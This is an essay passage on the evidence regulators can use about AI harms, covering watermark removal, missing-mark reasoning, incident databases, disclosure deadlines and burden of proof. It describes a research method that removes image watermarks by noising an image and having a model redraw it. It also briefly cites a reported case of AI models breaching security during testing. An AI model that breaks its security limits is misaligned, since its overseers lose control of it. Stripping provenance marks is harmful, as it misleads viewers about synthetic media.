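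Provenance marks are labels or hidden signals that identify a file as AI-made, and many are removed or lost. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2023), Xuandong Zhao and colleagues added noise to marked images and had another model redraw them. This removed 93% to 99% of the marks made by a method that had resisted earlier attacks. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that a mark in text could survive rewriting by people, but a detector then needed about 800 tokens on average, or roughly 600 words, which is far longer than a typical comment under a video. Labels stored alongside a file are even easier to lose. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded a labelled AI video to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it was not real, in a note in the description.

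A missing mark is weak evidence that a video is real. If one synthetic video in five still has its mark when people see it, a video that had a 50% chance of being synthetic before anyone checked for a mark still has a 44% chance after none is found. A surviving mark is strong evidence that a video is synthetic, unless a forger added it to a real one, but an investigator needs the developer's account records to learn who paid for the video. Neither the mark nor the records show whether the video changed a vote.

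Incident databases have the opposite weakness, because they usually contain only what somebody has already traced. One entry, the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is an AI-generated summary of break-ins that Anthropic itself had disclosed. The false tip could not have appeared in any database before October. These databases help people recognise a kind of failure they have seen before, but the number of entries depends on publicity as well as harm.

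A reporting duty with a deadline would fill some of the gap. *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that since September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products. But the 24 hours begin only when the company knows, so such a deadline would not have made Anthropic find the tip any sooner.

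### Lowering the threshold or moving the burden

An authority can lower the threshold of proof and act on weaker evidence, or it can move the burden of proof without changing the threshold. The Product Liability Directive does both. Its rule on excessive difficulty accepts a likely cause where courts would normally require more, though the preamble states that this is not "a reversal of the burden of proof". Its rule on refused disclosure moves the burden by requiring a company that withholds its records to prove that its product was safe.

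Moving the burden of proof to one side helps when that side has the evidence or could easily get it. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that a chatbot is harmful and needs 60% to suspend it. If it lowers the threshold to 30%, it will suspend the chatbot, probably wrongly. If it instead orders the company to compare heavy users with similar light users, the probability may rise well above 60% or fall close to zero, and the regulator can then make a better decision using the original threshold. India's Election Commission did the reverse when it demanded that critics submit names under oath, although it held the searchable electoral rolls.

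When nobody has the evidence, shifting the burden of proof only changes who loses. In *Borders v. King County*, neither Christine Gregoire nor the election officials knew how the felons had voted. If Gregoire had been required to prove that those votes had not elected her, she would have lost her office because the evidence did not exist. The law then has to settle how much doubt is tolerable. A lower threshold for intervention makes sense if a mistaken intervention would do little damage or if the harm would become permanent before better evidence was available.

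Moving the burden of proof also takes time, so it works best if the law requires companies to keep the right records before a dispute begins. If the law did not, an order to preserve data is an easy first step. If the company in the example hands over everything and the probability is still 30%, the regulator can no longer attribute the remaining doubt to secrecy and has to decide whether 30% is enough for the step it wants to take.
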